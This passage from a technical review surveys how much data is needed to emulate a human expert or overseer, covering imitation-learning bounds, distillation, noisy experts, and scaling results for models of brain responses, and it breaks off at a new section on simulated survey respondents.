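The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, as it does for a list of candidate systems. In the example above, each yes-or-no fact about the reviewer that halves the list reduces the data needed by about 139 episodes. The table shows the same calculation for three lists, assuming she chooses between two actions at each step.

| What the reviewer's choice may depend on | Candidate policies | Episodes needed |
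|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of situation | 2^50 | 7,500 |
| 50 kinds of situation, with a separate rule for each of 20 steps | 2^1000 | 139,000 |
| A million different histories | 2^1,000,000 | 139 million |

The second row shows that the horizon can still matter, because the size of the list can grow with it. If the expert may follow a different rule at every step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, and the quadratic growth returns when R equals H. Policies that use the same rule or the same network weights at every step avoid this.

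Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural-network experts. For a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, longer episodes did not noticeably widen the gap between the emulator and the expert. In a task where the model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length. They attribute this to the expert's policy, which has to be more complex to close longer sequences.

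Counting candidates gives poor estimates for large networks. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, for which the formula gives about two trillion episodes. Networks learn from far fewer, so the count greatly overstates how many behaviors need to be told apart in training. The bound is more useful for showing what data requirements depend on than for planning how many reviews to record.

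An emulator can get some of its prior knowledge from the environment. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyze an emulator that can try out actions but can't ask the expert anything. It experiments to learn how the environment responds, and uses the demonstrations only to work out what the expert is trying to achieve. As long as the expert's true goal is among the candidates, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of candidate goals instead of candidate policies. If there were 2^1000 policies but only 2^50 possible goals, the emulator would need about one-twentieth as many demonstrations.

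### Experts who act at random, and what questions add

The bound on squared distance still holds for experts whose responses vary, but a given distance allows larger differences in behavior. At a squared distance of 0.01, the emulator might approve insecure changes up to 10 percentage points more or less often than the reviewer. Halving that gap means cutting the squared distance to a quarter, which takes four times as much data.

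Li and colleagues list the known results for deterministic and random experts. To keep the lost reward below ε, an emulator needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε if the expert is deterministic, and generally proportional to 1/ε² if the expert chooses randomly. These rates correspond to learning-curve exponents of 1 and 0.5. Foster and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in general, even with only two candidate policies and an emulator that can question the expert. The slower term in their bound shrinks when the expert's random choices have little effect on the outcome, as when a reviewer opens the same files in a different order.

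They also prove that, when the list contains the expert and each candidate uses the same rule at every step, no method of asking the expert questions beats log-loss cloning on every problem. Questions can still help a lot on particular problems. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern but its second is simple. An emulator trained on records has to copy the first action, since the records don't show how to recover from a different one. An emulator that can ask questions ignores the pattern and learns how to recover, which takes a handful of episodes however complicated the pattern is.

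In another example, the expert never enters a certain situation, but her answer there would reveal which of two policies she follows. An emulator that deliberately goes there and queries her can identify her policy almost at once. DAgger doesn't get this benefit because it only queries her about situations the emulator reaches while imitating her.

### Continuous actions

The log-loss bound requires the emulator to sometimes choose exactly the same action as the expert. An emulator can match verdicts or words exactly, but not steering angles. If the expert always turns the wheel 10 degrees and the emulator always turns it 10.001, they never produce the same episode, so the squared Hellinger distance between them is 2, the maximum.

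*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the environment is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out on their own. For example, if each step multiplied an error by 1.1, 100 steps would multiply it by almost 14,000. The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces either a smooth deterministic policy or one that adds the same kind of noise in every situation.

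The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Both environments are stable without control inputs. Each expert's corrections keep her own environment stable but would make the other one unstable. The demonstrations can't be used to tell the environments apart, because they don't vary in the direction that would distinguish them. Doing nothing would be safe in both environments, but it wouldn't match the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that does match them makes one of the environments unstable, and small errors then grow at every step.

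Simchowitz and colleagues found several remedies. One is action chunking, where the emulator commits to several actions at a time without checking the result. This works because a stable environment damps errors when the emulator isn't reacting to them. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise and can vary its randomness with the situation. In their simulations of a hard stable system, ordinary behavior cloning built up large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Applying no control started out worse than the learned policies but eventually beat them all.

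The third remedy is to collect demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out, so that even simple behavior cloning keeps errors under control. The first two remedies don't help if the environment itself may be unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in that case, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that can't interact with the environment or the expert.

An emulator can also round its actions, choosing from a finite set such as steering angles in whole degrees. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the environment is stable and similar situations lead to similar probabilities over the rounded actions. Equal-width bins tend to meet the second condition better than rounding schemes learned from data, which can be accurate on average and still cause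 large losses. More demonstrations don't remove the rounding error, so the learning curve flattens at a level set by the size of the bins.

### Experts who remember the whole episode

A policy that depends only on the current situation can't copy an expert who also takes the past into account. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, study experts with an attitude to risk, such as a trader who becomes cautious after a run of gains. They want the emulator to match the whole distribution of total rewards, including how often the expert does very well or very badly. In one of their examples, episodes last only three steps, yet every policy without memory fails to match this distribution by a wide margin, however much data it is trained on.

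Giving the emulator a full memory creates the opposite problem, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with S states and H steps, (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations can be too few. For 11 states and seven steps, this is 999,999 episodes. With that many, the emulator's distribution of total rewards can still differ from the expert's by an average of at least 0.18 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). This holds for any method, even if the researcher knows the environment and the rewards perfectly.

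Even a large number of demonstrations can be too few. If a million histories are equally likely and the expert has a separate rule for each, 999,999 episodes miss about 37% of the histories, and the emulator can only guess what the expert would do after those. The last row of the table above is similar, with 139 million episodes required.

Lazzati and Metelli avoid the exponential growth by relaxing the goal. They replace total variation, which treats a total reward of 10.1 as completely different from 10, with Wasserstein distance, which counts the difference as an error of 0.1. The emulator then needs to track only the current state, the step number and a rounded running total of the rewards. It matches the distribution of the expert's total rewards without learning what she would do after each particular history. The same approach might work for an overseer if a short summary, such as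 how many bugs she has found in this programmer's work, contains most of what matters about the past, and if whoever collects the data knows which summary to record.

### An expert outside the policy class

All the favorable results above assume that the list of candidates contains the expert. If the emulator is too small or lacks information that the expert uses, the learning curve plateaus because even the best candidate has some error.

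A longer horizon can magnify that remaining error. Foster and colleagues show that if the best candidate picks the wrong action on 0.1% of steps, the reward lost over 100 steps can be on the order of 10% of R, even with unlimited data. They also show that the extra factor of H disappears if some candidate is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that becomes very large when a candidate gives almost no probability to episodes the expert produces. So an emulator that is slightly uncertain everywhere can be safer than one that is usually right but rules out some of the expert's behavior.

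A mismatch of this kind is normal in distillation, where a small language model learns from a large one. In off-policy distillation, the small model learns from responses that the large model wrote. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes the responses and learns from the probabilities that the large model assigns to each word. The on-policy method resembles DAgger because the small model gets feedback on situations that it reaches itself.

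On-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over the emulator's own responses, where q and p are the probabilities that the emulator and the expert, respectively, give a response. This penalizes responses that the expert would rarely give, but only weakly penalizes leaving out responses that the expert would give. It therefore suits an emulator that only has to behave acceptably. Log loss, which does penalize omissions, corresponds to forward KL divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the expert's responses.

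Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, show that common on-policy methods can settle on a bad policy. Their example has two candidate policies, one good and one bad. The bad one often visits a situation that the good one almost never reaches and would handle badly. If training starts with the bad policy, the good one looks worse on the data the bad one collects, so training never switches to it. Liu and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to situations that a candidate would rarely reach itself.

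They also find that off-policy data can be as good as on-policy data, and sometimes much better. When the expert reveals its full set of probabilities at each step, both kinds of data allow the same rate of learning. Off-policy data can be better when the expert reveals only the probability of the action taken. In on-policy learning, the emulator proposes the action, and finding out that the expert would choose it 1% of the time doesn't show which actions the expert prefers. Off-policy data provides that information because the expert chose the actions. With 1,000 possible actions, on-policy learning can need on the order of 100 times as many episodes.

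The two methods also aim at different targets when there are several experts. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that forward KL leads to the ordinary average of the experts' probabilities, and reverse KL to their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose one overseer would reject a flawed change with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.001. The ordinary average is 0.45, but the rescaled geometric mean is only about 0.09, so the careless overseer almost cancels out the careful one. If the second overseer is merely unsure, at 0.5, the rescaled geometric mean is 0.75, which is closer to the confident overseer than the ordinary average of 0.70.

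### Copying what the expert meant to do

An emulator can aim to reproduce everything the expert does, including slips, or only what she meant to do. The first goal needs no new theory, because an expert who makes slips is following a random policy, and the log-loss bound applies as long as the list of candidates includes that policy.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyze the second goal. At each step, their expert follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action from a noise distribution. The researcher sees only the noisy behavior but wants to match the clean policy. Even if the researcher knows the noise rate and the noise distribution, the guarantee for behavior cloning becomes

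squared distance to the clean expert ≤ C × (1 + ηκ) × (1 − η)^−(H+2) × log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here C is a constant, and κ limits how common an action can be among the slips compared with the clean policies. For deterministic policies, κ is 1.

The important factor is (1 − η)^−(H+2), which grows exponentially with the horizon H. With slips on 5% of steps (η = 0.05), it is about 3.1 at 20 steps and 187 at 100 steps. It grows this fast because a slip can leave the rest of the episode with no information about the clean policy. At this noise rate, 36% of 20-step episodes contain no slips, but only 0.6% of 100-step episodes do.

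Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method using only recorded episodes can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Their lower bound has an extra factor of η, which makes it about 20 times smaller at 5% noise, but it grows at the same rate. Going from 20 to 100 steps multiplies both bounds by about 61.

Asking the noisy expert about situations that the emulator reaches removes the exponential factor. The expert may still slip when she answers, but the slip doesn't affect the situations that follow. When the clean expert is deterministic, one algorithm needs a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the horizon. If slips occur on at most 5% of steps and are spread over many different actions, the noise increases the number of rounds needed by only about 10%.

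For experts in general, their algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to

H² × log|Π| / ((1 − η)² × ε²)

where ε is the target for the squared distance. This is polynomial in the horizon, but it isn't always an improvement. At 5% noise, and ignoring constants, it is smaller than the corresponding formula for recorded episodes only when episodes are longer than about 130 steps.

The general result requires knowing the noise rate and distribution. Without that knowledge or some further assumption, no one can tell slips from intentions by behavior alone. If a reviewer approves 5% of insecure changes, she may be overlooking the flaws or judging them harmless. The algorithm for deterministic experts doesn't need this knowledge because it assumes that slips are fairly rare and that no single wrong action accounts for too many of them. In effect, it treats the most common answer in each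 situation as the intended one. If the reviewer made the same mistake most of the time, the emulator would copy it as her intention.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory on a task where a small network adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes down each running sum. They trained a nearly perfect expert and then replaced its answer with a random digit on 20% of steps. After the first wrong digit, every later digit was random. About 0.3% of recorded episodes were correct throughout.

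With a clean expert, behavior cloning learned faster than any method that queried the expert. With the noisy expert, it learned nothing from 3 million episodes, while two versions of the new method reached perfect accuracy. Two standard forms of on-policy distillation also failed, although they queried the expert about the emulator's own work. They sampled each digit from the emulator's probabilities, which often produced a wrong running sum and made the expert's later answers useless. The new method always used the emulator's most likely digit. The noise was deliberately severe, and a human reviewer who makes a mistake usually doesn't answer at random from then on.

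The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a 1-billion-parameter language model as the expert and a 270-million-parameter model as the emulator. The expert solved 59.89% of the problems at its normal level of randomness, and the emulator solved 9.09% before training. With this expert, every method that queried the expert clearly beat behavior cloning, and the best reached about 40%. Since queries helped even without added noise, they probably helped because the smaller model could not represent the larger one.

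For the noisy version, Sriraman and colleagues raised the expert's randomness until it solved none of the problems and often produced meaningless text. Behavior cloning and standard on-policy distillation then ended at 0%. According to the main text, only the reverse-KL version of the new method still worked, but in the appendix the forward-KL version also rose above the emulator's original 9.09%. Either way, an emulator learned to solve problems from an expert whose complete answers were always wrong, because the expert's next-word probabilities still contained useful information.

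## Models of brain responses: how accuracy grows with recorded data

Researchers can test these theories on real animals and people by modeling their brain responses, and the conditions are unusually favorable. They choose the stimuli and can repeat them to measure the noise ceiling. Prediction errors don't compound, because a prediction doesn't affect which image the subject sees next.

### How an encoding model works

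An encoding model predicts neural activity from the stimulus. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, write its usual form as

R(t) = f(S(t)) × β

Here S(t) is the stimulus at time t, f turns it into a list of features, and R(t) is the predicted response. The features usually come from inside a neural network trained for another purpose, such as recognizing objects or speech. The weights β convert features into responses, and each neuron, electrode or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan) has its own set.

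Suppose a network computes 1,000 features for each image, and a researcher has recorded one neuron's responses to 5,000 images. She fits one weight per feature, usually by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. She then predicts the neuron's responses to new images and scores the predictions by their correlation with the recorded responses. For a whole brain area, she reports the average or median score over its neurons.

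Raw correlations are hard to compare because some recordings are much noisier than others. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) estimated an average noise ceiling, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach given the noise, of 0.98 for one set of electrode recordings from monkeys and 0.30 for one set of human EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp). A raw correlation of 0.30 would therefore reach the ceiling for the EEG but less than a third of it for the monkey recordings. To account for this difference, many researchers divide the raw correlation by the ceiling.

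In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) predicted the brain responses of people watching films and television. They measured the responses with fMRI, a scan that tracks blood oxygen, and averaged the signal within 1,000 brain regions. Their corrected correlation was 0.54, which they describe as 54% of the explainable variance. But explained variance is the square of the correlation, so the model captured only about 30% of the explainable variance.

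### Data and model size in the mouse visual cortex

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of single neurons. Its dataset covers more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice, recorded in 323 sessions, with over 150 billion measurements. The mice ran on a wheel while they watched natural movies, still images and artificial patterns. The researchers used a microscope to track calcium signals, from which software estimated the neurons' firing, and also recorded running speed and pupil movements.

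Willeke and colleagues trained each model to fill in hidden parts of a recording, so a single model could do several tasks. It could predict the next second of neural activity from the previous second, or predict the activity of some neurons from 256 others recorded at the same time. It could do either with or without the video. It could also predict behavior from neural activity.

The models had 1 million to 300 million parameters. These counts must exclude the 128 numbers that the model learns for each neuron, since those alone come to nearly 300 million for the full dataset. "Model size" therefore means the size of the part that all neurons share.

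The table gives correlations on held-out recordings from the same seven mice. The behavior column averages the scores for gaze, pupil size and running speed.

| Training sessions | Shared parameters | Forecast | Forecast with video | From other neurons | From other neurons, with video | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 million | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 323 | 1 million | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
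| 323 | 5 million | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 323 | 20 million | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 323 | 80 million | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 323 | 300 million | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

At 5 million parameters, using 40 times as many sessions raised the score for the forecast with video from 0.25 to 0.32 and the behavior score from 0.59 to 0.69. Increasing the model from 5 million to 80 million parameters, with the data fixed at 323 sessions, raised the score for the forecast with video by only 0.02 but the behavior score by 0.08. A further increase to 300 million parameters changed no score by more than 0.01.

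Willeke and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions, and every size improved with more data. The larger models beat the smaller ones only once they had enough data, after which their lead widened. The 80-million-parameter model was still improving beyond 100 sessions on tasks that included video. Willeke and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data now limits such models.

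Accuracy rises steadily but slowly with more data. For the forecast with video, each doubling of the number of sessions added about 0.013 on average to the smaller model's correlation. At that rate, another 0.07 would require about 13,000 sessions. On the same eight sessions, an earlier model built for this task scored 0.18, so switching to OmniMouse's design improved the forecast as much as the 40-fold increase in data did.

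Willeke and colleagues didn't correct these correlations for the noise ceiling, and they scored each prediction against the response to a single presentation of the stimulus. A correlation of 0.34 might therefore be far from the best possible score or fairly close to it. They report that some of the larger models overfitted, which suggests a shortage of data, but they would need to measure the ceiling to know how much the models could still improve. The ceiling would also differ between tasks, because the activity of neighboring neurons can help predict fluctuations that can't be predicted from the video alone.

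The extra sessions probably came mostly from other mice, since all seven test mice were already in the smallest collection. The results are therefore mainly evidence of how much an emulator of one animal gains from recordings of others, and weaker evidence of how much it gains from longer recordings of the same animal.

### Better features and better mappings

Gokce and colleagues distinguished two kinds of data that an encoding model depends on. Pretraining data, such as labeled photographs, shapes the network that supplies the features. Paired data (stimuli and the brain responses to them) determines the mapping from features to responses.

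They compared over 600 vision networks on eight datasets: three of electrode recordings from monkeys, two of human fMRI, two of EEG, and one of MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. For each brain area, they chose the network layer that predicted it best, fitted the mapping by ridge regression, and divided the correlation on held-out images by the noise ceiling. They call the result alignment. To describe how alignment S depends on pretraining, they fitted

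S = E − A (X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where X is the number of pretraining images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. This is the earlier learning curve turned over for a score that rises, so E is the level at which it flattens. The added constant, λ, adjusts the start of the curve.

Alignment rose with all three measures of pretraining and then flattened on every dataset. Adding images helped more than adding parameters. Larger networks from other sources, which Gokce and colleagues hadn't used to fit the curves, followed the same trends. The plateau, which the researchers call saturation, is well below the noise ceiling. The networks they later fine-tuned still averaged only about 0.53, where 1 would mean reaching that ceiling.

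A network's design mattered most when it had little pretraining. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modeled on the visual system, scored well after very little training, while vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about image structure, did poorly. With enough images, the transformers caught up and could overtake CORnet-S. The theory of imitation learning describes the same tradeoff between prior knowledge and data.

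Alignment rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of image-response pairs used in fitting, so each doubling added about the same amount. The fitted curve levels off above about 0.9 for one of the monkey datasets and at around 0.8 for one of the fMRI datasets. For the other four datasets in this analysis, the fitted curves rise to 1.

The last of these results is a very long extrapolation, because on one of the EEG datasets the linear mapping reached only 0.245 with all the available data. The EEG curves of Mauricio and colleagues showed that fitted limits are unreliable even over shorter ranges, so the fitted limit of 1 is better read as a sign that the measured curve hadn't yet begun to flatten.

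Both findings can hold because the two kinds of data reduce different errors. Even a perfectly fitted mapping can't predict a response that depends on something missing from the features. Better pretraining can add the missing features, but eventually the network has learned most of what it can about the response from photographs. The other error comes from estimating the mapping's weights. In the pretraining comparison, each voxel's mapping had up to 30,000 weights, while the largest training set had about 22,000 images. With more weights than images, many mappings fit the recorded responses equally well, and additional image-response pairs help to choose between them.

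Paired data can also improve the features themselves. Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned networks on brain responses while continuing to train them on photographs. Alignment generally increased with the number of recordings, and the benefit usually carried over to other datasets, even those recorded with a different type of instrument. But the gains were small. In one vision transformer, average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535. OmniMouse, by contrast, learns its visual features entirely from neural recordings, so more sessions can improve both its features and its mappings.

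### More hours or more people

Most learning curves from other recordings also keep rising, but slowly. D'Ascoli and colleagues used a dataset with more than 80 hours of fMRI per person, and their model's score was still rising with the amount of data they used. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* found that accuracy grew logarithmically with the amount of data from people listening to speech.

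Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, studied the reverse problem of inferring what a person saw from the brain's response. They combined eight datasets totaling 84 volunteers, 498 hours of recording and 2.3 million responses to images. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of data quantity and showed no plateau.

Models needed far more data when the recordings were noisier. To reach a correlation of 0.01 between the inferred and true image features, a model needed 57 trials from the strongest type of fMRI scanner, about 2,300 from MEG and about 5,000 from EEG. The fMRI scanner is also the most expensive, at an estimated $1,093 an hour compared with $263 for EEG.

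The gains came mainly from recording each person for longer. In the dataset with the most people, going from 24 to 48 volunteers raised the correlation by 0.004, which was not statistically significant. In two of the fMRI datasets, adding people sometimes made the results worse.

Mauricio and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion using EEG. For most of their models, recording each volunteer for longer helped very little once there were enough volunteers. They estimate that about two minutes of imagined movement per person is then enough, or one night of sleep for a model that classifies sleep stages. On the sleep data, however, most of the fitted curves depended more on the amount of data per person. When they held the total amount of data fixed for one model, how they divided it between more people and longer recordings usually made little difference.

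The most likely explanation for the disagreement is the choice of test. Banville and colleagues tested on the same people they had trained on, so more hours of recording gave the model more data on the brains it was tested on. Mauricio and colleagues tested on people absent from the training data, where a wider range of people matters more. The tasks also differed, and classifying sleep stages requires much less detail about the individual than reconstructing a picture. Emulating one particular overseer is closer to what Banville and colleagues did.

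Chen, Wang and Yue (2026, *iBrain*) trained a model on unlabeled recordings from electrodes inside the brain, then fine-tuned it to infer movements from the firing of individual neurons. Increasing the unlabeled data from 500 to 7,160 hours reduced the unexplained variance from 11.8% to 8.6% on one task and from 11.3% to 9.7% on another. The gains were smaller beyond 2,000 hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that recordings from the same subject and session largely repeat one another, so the variety of the data grows more slowly than the number of hours.

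Labeled trials from the task itself had a much larger effect. With all 7,160 hours of pretraining, using all the labeled trials instead of a tenth of them cut the unexplained variance from 18.3% to 8.6% on the first task and from 41.2% to 9.7% on the second.

### Modeling a new individual from little data

An emulator needs less data about a new individual if it has already learned what that individual has in common with others. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested this in mice in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Their network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to estimate what the mouse could see, and another uses running and pupil size to represent the mouse's state. A large shared core combines this information into visual features, and a readout translates the features into the activity of each neuron.

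The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each of four new mice. For comparison, they trained complete networks from scratch on the new mice alone.

The networks trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes of recordings to exceed a median corrected correlation of 0.65 in all four mice. Those with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes. Much of the difference comes from how little the readout has to learn. For each neuron, it learns two coordinates, which give the position in the visual field where the neuron responds, and 512 weights on the core's features. Learning how a mouse's visual system turns moving images into such features takes far more data, but the core has already learned this.

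The method is most useful when no more data can be collected. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded a mouse's visual cortex and then sliced the tissue to map its connections under an electron microscope. The recordings averaged 42 minutes each. Networks trained from scratch on them had median corrected correlations between 0.48 and 0.65, and using the shared core raised the range to 0.58–0.76.

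Sharing a model across people has also improved accuracy, though by less. D'Ascoli and colleagues got an average score of 0.31 when they trained one model on four people and 0.29 when they trained a separate model for each. Gokce and colleagues tried a mapping with one part shared by all the people in a dataset and a small part for each person. It scored 0.527 on average, compared with 0.503 for the same kind of mapping without sharing and 0.516 for ordinary linear mappings. It used about 21 million parameters, compared with 230 million for the linear mappings. But the linear mappings still did better on two of the six datasets, so sharing doesn't always make up for a less suitable mapping.

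Recordings from other people, made with a different instrument, can improve predictions of a person's brain responses. Vaidya and colleagues fine-tuned a speech network on fMRI from people who had each listened to 18 to 20 hours of stories. They then used the network's features to predict signals from electrodes on the surface of the brain in nine other people, all patients, who had each listened to a single 30-minute podcast. The improvement grew with the logarithm of the number of stories used in fine-tuning, even though the scans measured the brain only once every two seconds and the electrode signals change much faster. The effect was small. The power of the prediction errors fell by about 1% for slow changes in the signal and 0.6% for faster ones.

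These results are hard to compare with Banville and colleagues' finding that adding people barely helps. The results may differ because a core saves the most data when the new individual's own recordings are too short for a model to learn the common part. The savings also depend on how much individuals have in common. Neurons in the visual cortex do much the same work in different mice, but human reviewers' judgments might have less in common.

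### Predictions for unfamiliar stimuli

A high score on new movies shows only that a model works on movies, so Wang and colleagues also tested their networks on still images and four types of artificial stimulus, including moving stripes, flashing dots and patterns of noise. No part of the networks had been trained on any of these. With the shared core and 16 minutes of recordings from the new mouse watching natural video, the median corrected correlation for moving stripes exceeded 0.55. Networks without the shared core needed over an hour of recordings to do as well.

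They also checked whether the model had learned what individual neurons respond to. They showed the same artificial stimuli to three mice and to the models of those mice, then compared each neuron's preferred stripe angle in the mouse and in the model. The median difference was 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, and 7 degrees when they included neurons with weaker preferences, 43% in all. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a similar model of the signals the retina sends to another part of the mouse brain. That model also learned from natural movies and generalized to artificial stimuli.

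Natural movies are helpful training data because they contain many combinations of shape, contrast and motion, which draw out a wide range of responses. Artificial stimuli made of stripes and dots are largely simpler versions of what appears in movies, so predicting responses to them accurately is weaker evidence that a model will do well on stimuli with features its training data lacked.

In a harder test, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained their model mainly on six seasons of the television series *Friends* and four films. It scored 0.32 on the seventh season, uncorrected for the noise ceiling. On six unfamiliar films and programs it averaged 0.21, about a third lower, with scores from 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction* to 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

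Some of this drop may come from the recordings rather than the model. A silent film gives the auditory cortex little to respond to, so the signal there may be mostly noise, which would lower the ceiling. d'Ascoli and colleagues measured the ceiling only on two of the training films, so we can't tell how much of the drop reflects distribution shift. Finding out would require showing participants the unfamiliar films twice.

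### Whether a good score identifies the right model

Neuroscientists often want to know how the brain produces its responses, as well as what the responses will be. If a network with feedback connections predicts neurons' responses better than one without, they might infer that the brain uses feedback in the same way. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested this kind of inference by replacing the brain with an artificial network of known structure.

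The researchers used six well-known vision networks with very different designs. For each target network, they recorded 3,000 units in a given layer as if they were neurons, then tried to predict the recordings using networks of each of the six designs. The recordings contained no noise, and the candidates always included the correct design, usually trained from a different random starting point. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better on a brain.

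Linear regression usually gave the correct design the highest score, but for several layers in three of the targets, a wrong one scored highest. In some cases the target was ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, but the highest score went to CORnet-S, which has them. From that result, a neuroscientist would have wrongly concluded that the target had feedback connections. In many other cases the correct design's lead was too small to be statistically significant.

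The mistake is possible because regression can reweight and combine thousands of features. Two networks may compute their features differently, but their scores will be almost equal if one network's features can be recombined to approximate the other's on the test images.

Han and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment, a measure that asks whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar, without fitting any weights. This gave the correct design the highest score for every target they tested, but some wrong designs came close. To measure how clearly a method separates them, they defined an identifiability index:

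index = (score of the correct design − average score of the others) / (sum of the same two numbers)

If the correct design scores 0.80 and the others average 0.76, the index is only about 0.03. The index also varied with the kind of images, so the choice of stimuli matters for telling explanations apart, as it does in system identification.

Scores also cluster near the top on real recordings. When Han and colleagues compared a range of networks with recordings from monkeys, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03 in three of the four visual areas. In the fourth, the primary visual cortex, the best networks were designed to imitate known properties of that area. Gokce and colleagues likewise found that different designs converge as pretraining increases. These small differences provide little basis for choosing between explanations of how the brain works.

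An emulator can be useful on familiar inputs without having the right internal structure. But when two models with nearly equal scores predict different responses to an input outside the test set, the scores give almost no reason to prefer one. To find out which is more accurate, researchers can look for stimuli on which the models' predictions differ and record the brain's responses to them.

### How many labels a brain recording is worth

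Some researchers want to use brain recordings to train better AI models, including for safety. They need to know whether a recording improves a model more than labels bought with the same money. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026) answer this question in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* for a simple mathematical model with only linear relationships and Gaussian noise.

Let ε(n_B, n_T) be the error after training on n_B brain recordings and n_T task labels. They define the exchange rate ρ by

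ε(n_B, n_T) = ε(0, n_T + ρ n_B)

For example, if 10,000 labels and 1,000 recordings give the same error as 12,000 labels alone, each recording is worth two labels.

The method first uses the recordings to find which aspects of the input the measured brain activity responds to. It then learns the task from labels, with a penalty for relying on anything else. If people solve the task by attending to a few aspects of an image, the learner can use the recordings to identify which others to ignore, leaving fewer weights to estimate from the labels.

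When labels are plentiful, the exchange rate is approximately

ρ = ((d − k) / d) × σ² / (n_B m² / (d − k) + δ)

Here d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of brain features and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The misalignment m measures how much the task depends on things that do not affect the recorded activity. The last term, δ, reflects how hard it is to learn the brain features from noisy recordings. Recordings therefore help most when labels are noisy, the brain uses few features and those features suit the task.

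The number of recordings is in the denominator, so each additional one is worth less. Their total value approaches a limit of

σ² (d − k)² / (d m²)

labels. Take images of 64 by 64 pixels, which have 4,096 dimensions, with 410 brain features and a label noise of 1. If the task's true weights have a total length of 1 and the misalignment is 0.05, no number of recordings can be worth more than about 1.3 million labels. If the misalignment is 0.5, the limit drops to about 13,000. Since the limit is fixed, the fraction of labels saved shrinks toward zero as the number of labels grows.

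With large amounts of both kinds of data, all of this value comes from inputs that vary in ways the brain ignores. A model trained with recordings may therefore lose less accuracy if such variation becomes more common in use. For some adversarial inputs, however, the exchange rate is negative, meaning that the recordings make the model worse.

Lewis and colleagues also find that recordings irrelevant to the task can help slightly, because any such penalty constrains the learner. An experiment that reports a small benefit from brain data therefore needs a control, such as recordings matched to the wrong images. Gokce and colleagues ran a similar control and confirmed that their gains in alignment from fine-tuning were real. But fine-tuning on brain data lowered their vision transformer's accuracy at classifying photographs from 78.3% to 76.9%. That network already had many labeled photographs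 to learn from, and the theory predicts the least benefit in that case.

Whether to collect recordings at all depends on their price. If a recording costs c_B and a label costs c_T, it is worth buying some recordings with a large budget only if

(c_T / c_B) × ((d − k) / d) × (σ² / δ) > 1

Lewis and colleagues simulated a case that they deliberately made favorable to brain data. Even there, recordings were no longer worth buying once each cost 20 times as much as a label. Banville and colleagues estimate that an ordinary fMRI scanner costs $935 an hour. If a human labeler costs $20 an hour and labels images as fast as the person in the scanner views them, a recording costs about 47 times as much as a label.

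## Simulated survey respondents: what more data about a person adds

A language model has already learned a lot about how people answer questions, so an emulator built on one needs a person's records mainly to learn how that person differs from others. Wang and colleagues similarly trained a visual core on eight mice, then fitted it to new mice with little extra data. Researchers can measure what the personal records add by asking the person and the emulator the same new survey question.

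### How a language model answers as a particular person

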